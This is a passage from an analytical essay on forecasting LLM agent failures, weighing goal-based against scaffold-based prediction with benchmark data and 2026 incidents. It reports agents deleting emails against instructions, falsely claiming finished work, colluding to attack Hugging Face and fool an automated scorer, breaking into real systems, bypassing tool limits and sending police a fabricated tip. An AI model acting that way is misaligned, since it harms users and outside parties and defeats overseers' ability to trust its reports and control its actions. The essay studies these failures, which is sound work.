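The summaries omitted the instruction about as often in the inbox experiment (75% of sessions) as they omitted rules in the program-building task (79% of cases). When the instruction was missing, the agent deleted emails in 37% of inbox sessions, but agents building programs broke a missing rule in only 0.6% of cases. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the cases are much shorter than whole sessions. The goal left in the summary may also explain much of the gap. An agent with a summary about clearing out an inbox has a reason to delete emails at almost every step, whereas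 an agent rebuilding a program can often make progress without going online.

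## How much of the failure lies in the software around the model?

A calendar check in the scaffold might have kept the booking agent from reporting a room it didn't have. Some other failures point to the scaffold too, including the unbounded loops that IAL-SCAN found in published code and the AppWorld scaffolds that never recorded a failure. The strongest test is to change the scaffold while keeping the model and task fixed, and see whether the failure changes.

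If a failure disappears when the same model runs in a different scaffold, the original scaffold is at least partly responsible. If the failure appears in every scaffold, the model or the task is the more likely cause.

Often a failure depends on both the model and the scaffold. In an invented example, a hasty model falsely reports a booking in 30% of runs when the scaffold doesn't check the calendar and in 2% when it does. A careful model falsely reports one in 2% of runs either way. How much of the failure lies in the scaffold therefore depends on which model is running in it.

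### The same models in five scaffolds

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The agent typically had to work with almost 200 files, some out of date or contradictory. Each model attempted each task nine times in each scaffold, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One pairing of model and scaffold was left out, so there were 53,100 runs in total. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its task.

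The table gives the percentage of runs that passed for seven of the models, and the average for the eleven models that ran in all five scaffolds.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
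| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.3 | 19.7 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 15.1 |
| Average of eleven models | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. Koc and colleagues analyzed the variation in the eleven models' 55 scores, measured as squared differences from the overall average. They attributed 95.7% of it to the model, 0.4% to the scaffold and 4.0% to particular pairings of the two, though the last figure also includes chance variation.

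This result doesn't favour goal-level prediction. All the agents had the same tasks, so a forecast based only on the task would have given the same pass rate for GPT-6 Luna in Claude Code, which passed 15% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in Pi, which passed 65%.

The shares also depend on which models one compares, because including very weak models increases the share attributed to the model. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the scaffold for 16.5%. Without Muse Wonder Full, which scored well below the other four, the same calculation gives about 15% for the model and 47% for the scaffold. Knowing the scaffold therefore helps more than knowing the model when predicting how one of those four will perform.

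The scaffold averages also hide effects that cancel out. Claude Code was the best scaffold for five of the twelve models and the worst for five others. GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 10 points lower in Claude Code than its average in the other scaffolds, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 5 points higher. The three OpenAI models also made more than twice as many tool calls in Claude Code as they did on average, but nobody has shown that this is why they did worse.

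### Runs that produce nothing

In a few pairings of model and scaffold, the agent often finished without producing any files. Koc and colleagues inferred this when a run failed every criterion of its task. The rate for Muse Wonder Full was 18.9% in Claude Code, but no more than 0.4% in any other scaffold. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it was about 13% in Claude Code and 14% in Pi, compared with at most 1.3% elsewhere.

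Empty submissions explain almost all of Gemini's weakness in Claude Code and Pi. Excluding those runs would raise its pass rate to about 62% in Claude Code and 63% in Pi, in line with its results in the other three scaffolds. Someone who had watched Gemini work well in OpenClaw and predicted its behavior from its goals would have had no reason to expect it to submit nothing in Pi. Its pass rate in Pi also fell from 61.3% at the lowest reasoning effort to 46.0% at the highest, although eleven of the twelve models did better on average with more effort.

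The scaffold can also change which mistake a model makes on a single task. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for four people and name the files that settled the budget and timing questions. Across all models and scaffolds, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine runs in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. The sample is small, and the researchers may have chosen a striking example, but the request and the model were the same in both scaffolds.

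These comparisons can't show which part of a scaffold is responsible, because a swap changes the standing instructions, the tools and the rest of the software all at once. The scores are also approximate. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the attempts at 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own. Human graders who reviewed a sample of its decisions agreed with 89.9% overall, but with only 64 of the 80 failing grades.

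### Larger differences between scaffolds

ShellBench compared five well-developed scaffolds, so it can't show how much a poor one would reduce performance. The gap was much larger on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks for agents that operate Apple computers. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the tasks when run in OpenClaw, but 39.2% when working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

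Most of the advantage came from OpenClaw's library of ready-made instructions for common chores. On tasks the library covered, the model succeeded 89.4% of the time in OpenClaw and 55.9% with screenshots alone. On the other tasks, OpenClaw had no advantage, and most models did worse in it than in the basic setup. A forecaster would need to know both which scaffold the agent was using and whether somebody had already written instructions for the chore.

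A scaffold's results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Greyling's *Agent = Model + Harness* reports that on a benchmark called Harness-Bench, the same pool of models scored 76.2 in a scaffold called NanoBot and 52.4 in one called OpenClaw. Yet OpenClaw had the highest average on ShellBench. Several of the researchers behind ShellBench work on OpenClaw, but its lead was only a hundredth of a point, which hardly matters.

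Scaffolds can also affect how agents fail without much affecting how often. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares several coding scaffolds with two models. For a given model, pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and all but the largest gap could have been chance. But each scaffold had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. In Goose, reasoning errors were the most common. In OpenHands-SDK, agents tended to check their work badly or run out of turns, and in OpenCode they tended to idle until time ran out.

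This is good evidence for design-level prediction. Someone who had seen only one of the models in these scaffolds could have predicted how the other would usually fail, while the task description would have helped little. The evidence covers only two models, though, so the pattern may not hold for others. The empty runs in ShellBench depended on the combination of model and scaffold, not on the scaffold alone.

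### Changing one part of the scaffold

Developers often change a scaffold to remove a particular failure. In November 2025, Anthropic's engineers described agents that built large programs over many sessions, starting each one with no memory of the last. According to ericfode's summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, these agents tried to build too much at once and ran out of context partway through. An agent in a later session would find the existing work and wrongly declare the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

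To remedy this, the engineers kept the missing information in files. As AI Engineer (2026) describes it, an initial agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each flagged as passing or failing its tests. It also sets up a progress file, a start-up script and a repository that stores each version of the code. Later sessions build the program bit by bit. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* adds that the agents tested their work in a web browser.

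If these files prevent an agent from declaring the work finished too early, its earlier mistake may have had little to do with how firmly it pursued the goal. An agent that finds a half-built program and no list of what is missing can easily misjudge how much remains. Someone forecasting from the agent's goal could have predicted the mistake if they knew what the new session's input contained.

Missing information doesn't explain every early stop. A later engineering report from Anthropic describes models that start wrapping up as they near what they take to be their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction wasn't enough to stop it, so the engineers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover. This fits the idea that an agent can stop early because it believes it is running out of context, although a fresh session also removes everything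 else that has built up there.

Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so the engineer dropped the fresh sessions and used compaction to handle the long record. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns more generally that developers build scaffolds around what they assume a model can't do, and that those assumptions can become outdated when the model improves.

### Adding an outside check

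The same Anthropic report compares a single agent with a much larger scaffold. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and started from the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people design and play simple video games. The single agent produced a program that looked right, but when the engineer tried to play a game, the characters didn't respond to the controls.

The larger scaffold divided the job among three agents:

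1. A planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features.
2. A builder worked on the features in ten stages, agreeing with a tester before each stage on what would count as finished.
3. The tester used the running program as a person would, and sent the work back if it failed. One stage alone had 27 criteria.

This time the characters moved and the game was playable, though a wall blocked the way in one level. The run cost more than 20 times as much. Since the model could build a working game, a lack of ability can't fully explain the first failure. But there was only one run of each kind, and the larger scaffold also had a fuller specification and far more computing time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tester.

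Separating the tester from the builder didn't make the tester strict. At first it would find a real problem, decide it was minor after all, and approve the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable. A forecaster who read "independent tester" in the scaffold's description and assumed competent testing would have made the usual mistake of inferring competence from a goal, this time about the tester.

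When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting most of it at once made the results worse without showing which parts had mattered, so he began removing one part at a time. The newer model could work without the ten stages, but without the planner it built programs with fewer features. The tester still helped on the hardest parts of a job but was no longer needed for work the model could already do reliably. Removing one part at a time is closer to a controlled test than swapping whole scaffolds, though the engineer reports his judgments of the results rather than success rates.

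### Evidence that agents didn't use

Researchers can also study failed runs to find out whether a scaffold could have prevented the failures. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University, who also re-examined the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task and send each other messages. Nearly all the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on research questions.

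For each run, the study identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of the runs, this error was a wrong decision made despite adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it:

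- In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

Under Dennett's rule, a forecaster should assume these agents knew what the evidence showed. If the agents' silence meant they hadn't taken in the evidence, that assumption would have been wrong in most of the 41 runs. It would be more accurate in the other 19, but the forecaster would then expect the agents to act on what they knew.

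In 29 runs, an agent or tool detected that something was wrong. Agents responded in 34 runs, some after only expressing doubt. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Usually the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same loop returned in another form.

The Villanova figures describe failed runs and don't measure how often agents repair their mistakes. The study included only runs that failed, and in each one it selected an error that had lasted until the failure, which excluded any error the agent had fully repaired. In most of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, by contrast, the agent had recovered from an error.

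Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence might have caught 74% of the errors, and rechecking beliefs against the environment might have caught 43%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the instructions, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, and the untuned tester in Anthropic's experiment suggests a judge may identify a problem and still approve the work.

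A language model, Claude, made all of these annotations, and the study doesn't measure how well they agree with a human annotator's. As a partial check, the researchers compared Claude's annotations of 88 runs with existing human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude's annotation was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. Claude placed the error earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may come after the first error.

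An older approach is to label the visible failure. In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues published MAST, a list of ways multi-agent systems fail, such as repeating steps or stopping too soon. The Villanova study placed 44 of its runs in the MAST category "incorrect verification". The original errors in those runs included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 garbled handovers between agents. A better check of the final answer might catch a fabrication, but if a handover garbled the question, the checker also needs to see the user's original question.

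### Answers that no agent wrote

The clearest scaffold failure in the Villanova study recurred in runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the directing agent and stopped the run, and the experiment's software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The researchers found this pattern by reading the runs, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

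A text search of the whole Who&When collection found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the other 126 runs. The software supplied an answer in 25 of the 26. The people who labelled those 25 runs blamed the directing agent in 4 and a different agent, usually the one that browsed the web, in 21.

Some of those labels may be right, since an agent could have made a serious mistake before the filter stopped it. But the experiment's code wrote the final answer, so the agents' goals, beliefs and abilities can't explain it. Someone who had read the code could have predicted what it would print after the filter rejected a request, but not how often that would happen. An analyst who saw only the answer might easily have classed it as another case of an agent claiming to have finished.

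### Can anyone tell which run will fail?

An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even when the model, scaffold and task stay the same. In ShellBench, agents passed at least one of three attempts under the same conditions 61.2% of the time, but all three only 28.2% of the time, so 33% of these sets of three contained both a pass and a failure.

Several research groups have built programs that monitor a run and predict whether it will fail. The usual measure of their accuracy is the chance that a program gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. Published programs often score between 0.85 and 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

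Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, suspected that these programs mostly recognise hard tasks. In their example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a program ignores what happens in the runs and gives all attempts at the harder task the same high risk score, and all attempts at the easier task the same low one. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The program ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and gives equal scores to the 18 pairs that come from the same task. Counting each tie as half, it scores 0.90.

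In general,

overall score = w × (score within tasks) + (1 − w) × (score across tasks)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same model attempting the same task. In the example w is 18%, but in the large collections that the researchers studied it was below 0.07%. The overall score therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a program can pick out the failing attempt at a given task.

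The researchers measured the two abilities separately. The table shows their results for about 80,000 coding runs by three older models.

| What the predictor used | Overall score | Score within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the model's failure rate on the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

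The last row is the forecast someone could make from past results alone, using nothing from the run being predicted. It had the best overall score but couldn't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

Other methods did no better early on. Programs from other groups and predictors trained on a model's internal activity both scored close to 0.5 within tasks after one turn. In simulations based on one collection of recorded runs, stopping doubtful runs after five turns saved enough computing to solve more tasks only if the predictor scored roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within tasks, depending on the budget. The programs tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Using past results to choose which tasks to attempt worked much better. With one model and a tight budget, the model solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in order.

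Knowing the task also improved forecasts more than knowing the model did. In a collection of runs by 17 models, all in OpenClaw, forecasts based on a task's subject and difficulty rating had an overall score of 0.83, while those based on the model's name scored only 0.57. This doesn't contradict the large effect of the model in ShellBench, because Koc and colleagues averaged over the tasks before comparing models, which removed the differences between tasks.

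In the same OpenClaw collection, a model's record on its other attempts at a task gave an overall score of 0.89, and adding the complete record of the current run raised this only to 0.92. A forecast of success based on an agent's design should therefore have to beat a simple count of how often that agent has failed the task before. The count can't explain the failures, and it isn't available for a new task or a redesigned scaffold, so in those cases a forecaster has to rely on what is known about the agent's parts.

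A failure can have a definite cause even when early signals of it are weak. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error often came well before any visible sign of it, so a predictor may have little to detect in the first few turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that stronger models were harder to predict. Within tasks, their predictor scored 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 models but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that as agents improve, their remaining failures may become harder to spot from the run.

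## Can the goal description be repaired by adding the agent's limits?

People also forget, slip up and misjudge, yet we still explain their actions by their goals. If a human assistant books a room for the wrong Thursday, we suppose that she misread the calendar, not that she didn't want a room. Someone who defends goal-level prediction can treat an LLM agent the same way, by keeping the goal and adding whatever limits the agent turns out to have.

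Stich thinks Dennett holds people to too ideal a standard, and proposes a "derationalized" kind of intentional system. But a forecaster who stops assuming good reasoning needs another way to predict mistakes. We can mostly predict people's mistakes because we know from our own experience, well enough, how human memory works. For example, a colleague is more likely to forget an errand on a busy day than to forget her own name. We have no such familiarity with LLM agents, and what we know about people may mislead us about them.

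A defender of the goal description could add false beliefs or limited memory and attention to it, or replace the assigned goal with another, such as appearing to have finished the task. Any of these changes might improve forecasts of new runs, or might only redescribe a failure that has already happened.

### How many exceptions can a pattern survive?

A description can have exceptions and still be useful. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the example of a picture of five black squares, printed as 900 dots. Random noise has spoiled some of them. Copying the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way to describe it is to write "ten black, ten white, and so on" and list the dots that break the rule. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy.

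If a share p of the dots are wrong, a standard formula gives the approximate number of bits needed to list the exceptions:

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

A goal is well worth attributing to an agent if it correctly predicts nine in ten of the agent's yes-or-no choices, and occasional failures don't refute it. It would be useless if it got half of them wrong, since random guessing would do as well.

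Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Both can get rich. Dennett thinks the choice between their methods depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous an error is and how much effort one can spare.

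A manager who assumes the agent wants to book the room, and checks every fifth booking because some will be wrong, is betting like Jones, while an engineer who also knows when the scaffold will summarise the record is betting like Brown. Repairing a goal description means moving from Jones's position to Brown's, which is worthwhile only if the added detail helps to win more bets.

Anyone can divide data into pattern and noise in endless ways, so finding some pattern in old trajectories proves little. Dennett compares this to astrology, whose followers see detailed patterns in events. He points out that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

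### Adding a false belief

This repair works well for the coding agent that built a website in the wrong folder. If a forecaster had noticed the failed command at step 2 and assumed the agent falsely believed it was in the right folder, they could have predicted the next twenty steps from its goal.

This repair explains a long stretch of the agent's later behavior with one belief formed at step 2, so it does more than redescribe the failure. But it doesn't explain why the agent formed that belief without checking. A forecaster could have expected that only by knowing how often such agents act on unverified assumptions. The repair also doesn't explain why the agent failed to recover after an error message contradicted the belief at step 23.

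A goal description fits some failures only if we add a new belief at almost every turn. For the vending-machine agent that closed its business, we would have to add the belief that the business was failing, then that an executive team existed, then that a $2 fee was a cybercrime. Dennett warns against defending an interpretation by adding beliefs like this. His example is someone who insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, because of a fantasy she had, and so on.

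The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. It allows us to attribute beliefs and wants only when doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett wants the rule to exclude thermostats, but it also separates good repairs to a goal description from bad ones.

The logarithmic score can put a price on this. In an invented example, an analyst may choose among 1,000 possible false beliefs after watching the run. To allow for that freedom, each belief starts with a weight of 1/1,000, which costs ln 1,000, or 6.9 points. The right belief raises the probability of every action it explains from 5% to 90%, a gain of ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.9 points per action. For twenty actions,

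one belief that explains them all: 20 × 2.9 − 6.9 = +51

a separate belief for each action: 20 × (2.9 − 6.9) = −80

With these numbers, a false belief has to explain at least three actions before it is worth adding.

One can also test whether an agent acted on a false belief by changing its evidence for that belief. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*, the company argued that the models had reasonably taken the real systems for simulations. If that belief explains the break-ins, an agent that knew the systems were real should have stopped.

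In September, Anthropic reported such a test for the incident that worried it most. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer and had the model continue. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the false belief can't be the whole explanation. The test used a single transcript and doesn't show what the model would have done if it had been certain it was on the real internet.

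### Adding a limited memory and attention

Summer Yue's agent deleted emails, and she says this happened after compaction removed her instruction to wait. The obvious repair is to keep the goal of tidying the inbox and add that the agent forgets. This is partly right, because when Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the situation, the deletions began only after compaction.

But the word "forgets" leads to wrong predictions if we take it to mean human forgetting. A human assistant who has forgotten an instruction may remember it when she sees the delete button. The agent can recover it only if the text survives in the summary or in something else it reads. Human memory also fades gradually, whereas this agent lost the instruction all at once, when the record passed 100,000 tokens.

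Adding "it forgets" to the goal description doesn't show whether a trial with 200 emails was safe, because it doesn't give the record length at which the agent starts to forget. A more specific version, "it forgets whatever the summary omits when the record passes 100,000 tokens", does predict new cases, but it describes the scaffold.

Adding limited attention to the goal description has a similar problem. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals, some of the largest models tested did badly late in the task only if their record contained errors. This is evidence against explaining these models' late mistakes by tiredness or carelessness, since a tired person would do badly after a hundred sums even if all the earlier answers were right. To forecast how these models will perform, one has to know what is in the record.

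Distraction better explains why some of the web agents carried on with the previous task. If they were distracted, we would correctly expect unrelated material to do harm and a reminder might help, but we wouldn't expect an agent to ignore a reminder placed in its input just before it acts, as a few of them did.

### Replacing the assigned goal

A forecaster might also decide that the agent has been pursuing a different goal all along. For agents that claimed to have reviewed hundreds of files they never opened, the obvious alternative is that they were trying to appear finished. This explains why they made the claim about equally often however little they had read, since the report only had to look good.

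The replacement goal also leads to wrong predictions. An agent that wanted to look finished should avoid admitting a gap, but about a fifth of the reports on incomplete reviews admitted one. It should also keep up the appearance when asked, but Greenblatt's agents usually didn't. The goal could be amended to say that they wanted to look finished only until a user asked a direct question, but nobody would have added that condition without already knowing how the agents responded.

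The goal of looking finished doesn't explain loops either, because an agent that presses the same button forty times doesn't look finished. A forecaster who adds another goal for loops, and one more for abandoned businesses, ends up with a separate goal for each kind of failure.

A replacement goal is more convincing when the evidence for it comes from earlier behavior. For example, the two investment models that kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed had already shown that goal in their earlier trading. The goal of pleasing a grader has similar support, because researchers first chose what the versions of o3 would believe a grader wanted, then observed that the models broke promises depending on those beliefs.

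### Does the design do all the work?

Someone who prefers design-level prediction can object that all the successful repairs rely on facts about the design. "It forgets when the input is summarised" works because the scaffold has a summarising step at a known threshold. "It believes that silent commands have worked" works because testers have seen many agents assume this. Without those facts, the goal description would lead to the same predictions as before the repair.

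Dennett would probably accept much of this. He discusses two rival interpretations of a woman called Ella and admits that someone with enough detail, gathered early enough, might have predicted what she did at a critical moment. But gathering that detail would have meant dropping to the design or physical stance, because from the intentional stance it is part of the noise.

In a note, he ranks the physical stance above the design stance, and the design stance above the intentional stance, when their predictions conflict. But using the higher-ranked stances takes a lot of calculation and loses what he calls portability. The 100,000-token threshold illustrates the loss of portability. It predicts when one agent in one scaffold will lose an instruction but is useless for an agent with a different threshold, while the description "It is trying to clear the inbox" applies to both agents.

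The goal also helps predict what an agent will work on, which a list of limits does not. An engineer who knows only that an agent may drop instructions after compaction, repeat recent actions and claim success too early can't tell whether it will open an inbox or a spreadsheet, which files it will change or what its final message will be about. The goal predicts these things fairly well, even in runs that fail. The agent in the wrong folder still wrote web pages, and the agent that lost its instruction still searched for old emails.

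Dennett makes the same point with an example in which the shortcut saves far more computation. He imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Anyone who applies the rule to trillions of cells can work out the machine's next move with certainty. Someone who realises that the pattern is playing chess can guess the move in their head, but the guess may be wrong if the program plays badly or a stray piece of debris breaks it.

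The goal can even help predict how an agent will fail. The inbox agent violated its missing instruction far more often than the agents rebuilding programs violated theirs. Perhaps this is because only the inbox agent's remaining goal gave it a constant reason to do what the user had forbidden.

A critic could answer that the words in the input explain the agent's behavior better than the goal does. If the summary mentions emails, a program that continues text will produce more text about emails. The web agents kept looking for restaurants after the user had asked for a map. This supports the critic's view, because the recent text predicted their actions better than the request did.

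An experimenter could distinguish the two views by giving an agent requests that use nearly the same words for different purposes. If the purpose guides the agent, "List the promotional emails so I can delete them" and "List the promotional emails so I can answer them" should lead to different notes, groupings and follow-up offers. If only the vocabulary matters, the results should be similar. Capable models would very probably pass this simple test, so repeating it late in a long run, after the record had filled with text from another task, would be more informative.

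### The dispute over language models

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models require the intentional stance at all. Supporters point out that a language model's solutions come from training rather than from a programmer, and that describing the model as a stack of numerical layers doesn't help anyone who wants an answer from it. They argue that describing what the model knows and is trying to do is more useful to users and researchers.

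This argument compares the intentional stance with a weak rival, which asks what the programmers designed. One can instead treat training as the designer, much as biologists treat evolution as the designer of a wing. On this view, training designed an image classifier to sort pictures, and adding that it wants to sort them doesn't help. For a language model, one would ask what kinds of text it learned to continue and what earned high scores. These questions are useful when an agent copies its own failed actions or ends every run with a cheerful report. The answers are only a rough guide, though, because several tendencies may have earned the same scores but lead to different behavior on a new task.

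A goal description can predict an agent well on a hundred ordinary tasks without explaining why it works, and without that explanation we can't tell whether it will work on an unusual task. Yue's weeks of successful trials are an example. A defender of the intentional stance can require the description to cover new situations too, but they need to know something about the mechanism behind the behavior to choose one that will.

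Some defenders already mix the stances. They explain a chatbot that agrees with everything by saying both that it infers what the user wants to hear and that training rewarded answers people liked. They may also attribute beliefs and goals only within a single conversation, without supposing that the model has a lasting self. For agents, it is harder to decide what has the goal. A run may include ten summaries, several helpers and a handoff to a fresh session, and a goal attributed to one part need not hold for the whole.

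### When agents persisted too much

In some cases from 2026, the agents kept going, and a forecaster who expected them to loop or stop early would have done badly. The clearest case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied it at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research.

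OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents an impossible task. An agent like those in earlier examples might have repeated a failed step, or claimed success and stopped. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They divided up the work, and about 700 joined the attack, which they recognised was outside the scope of the test.

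Persistence explains this well, but it leaves open what the agents were trying to achieve. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says she first assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers. The records showed that they had already found a way to produce them. Most of the agents that joined the attack wanted information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Cotra had read about the attack and knew far more than any forecaster could have known beforehand, but she still attributed the wrong goal to the agents at first.

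The agents' behavior makes sense only if the goal description includes their false belief that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. This belief explains why they didn't simply submit the answers, why they tried to falsify their records, and why they were so interested in how the scorer worked. Adding it meets Bennett's unity condition better than most repairs do. A forecaster could also have predicted the belief, because the agents drew it partly from a published paper about the test.

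Even so, "each agent wants to pass its own test" would have described the agents poorly. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own run in order to get information for the others. Some of these volunteers already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But Cotra also found agents helping others when this did nothing for their own task. A goal attributed to the group fits better, but as far as is known, no one proposed it in advance.

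OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied agents that had found the message board. At most about 6% of all the agents took part in the exchange. Many of the rest may have had tasks they could solve, and some may have looped, stopped or lied. The incident shows that assuming that an agent will persist can be right, but we can't infer from it how often.

### Working around a restriction

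Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. Claude models exploited a basic flaw in a website's software, submitted real forms when they shouldn't have, reached restricted data and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence. When a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a university's calculation tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the site to finish the calculation. In another, a research model submitted a real government form after losing access to its practice copy.

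When these agents met an error, they found another way, which the booking agent failed to do. But a sensible assistant would also have known when to stop, and would have told the user that the tool was broken. Whether a goal-level forecast succeeds therefore depends on how we state the goal. If the goal is "get the calculation done", we would predict the workaround, but if it is "help the researcher without causing trouble", we would predict a message asking for advice.

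Persistence doesn't explain every case in the report. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page, a mistake a person could also make. The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, although nothing had blocked its task. It was inventing sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one page had a form for tips.

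Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive the police. Anat Lior, a law professor writing in PhillyVoice, gives an explanation based more on the system's design. The instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or making purchases, but didn't mention submitting a form. The model treated the list as complete and wrote a typical-sounding tip. Someone who knew both facts might have worried about any page with a form, but someone who imagined a person doing the same job probably wouldn't have, because a person would know not to invent evidence about a murder.

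Agents also sometimes stop when a persistent agent would have continued. The Decoder reports that in one of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, the model recognised that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise and ended the attack without being told to. Incident reports contain few such cases because an agent that stops in time usually leaves nothing to report.

### Did anyone know the goal beforehand?

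In most of these cases, people inferred the goal from the records afterward. The Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives. Mythos 5's repeated mentions of a simulation are a good reason to take that warning seriously. The Hugging Face investigators had better evidence because they could compare what the agents wrote with what hundreds of them did, but they too were explaining a past event.

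Persistence was at least a reasonable guess in advance because, as Lior points out, training may accidentally reward workarounds. This design-level reason for attributing a goal also suggests that the goal should predict behavior well on tasks like those where training rewarded persistence.

If an analyst can wait until after the run to decide whether the agent's goal was to persist or to look finished, the two goals together fit almost any outcome, so the analyst can't use them to predict what the agent will do.

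A forecaster could avoid this by stating beforehand when each goal applies. Perhaps agents persist when they expect a program to test the result, and claim success early when they expect someone to read only their report. The Hugging Face agents expected an automated scorer, while the agents that skipped files had to write a one-page brief. Anthropic's cases are harder to place, because the public accounts don't establish what each model expected. Researchers could test the rule by giving agents the same impossible task and telling them in advance either that a program will test the result or that someone will read only their report. They could then count how many agents look for a workaround, falsely claim success or admit that they are stuck.
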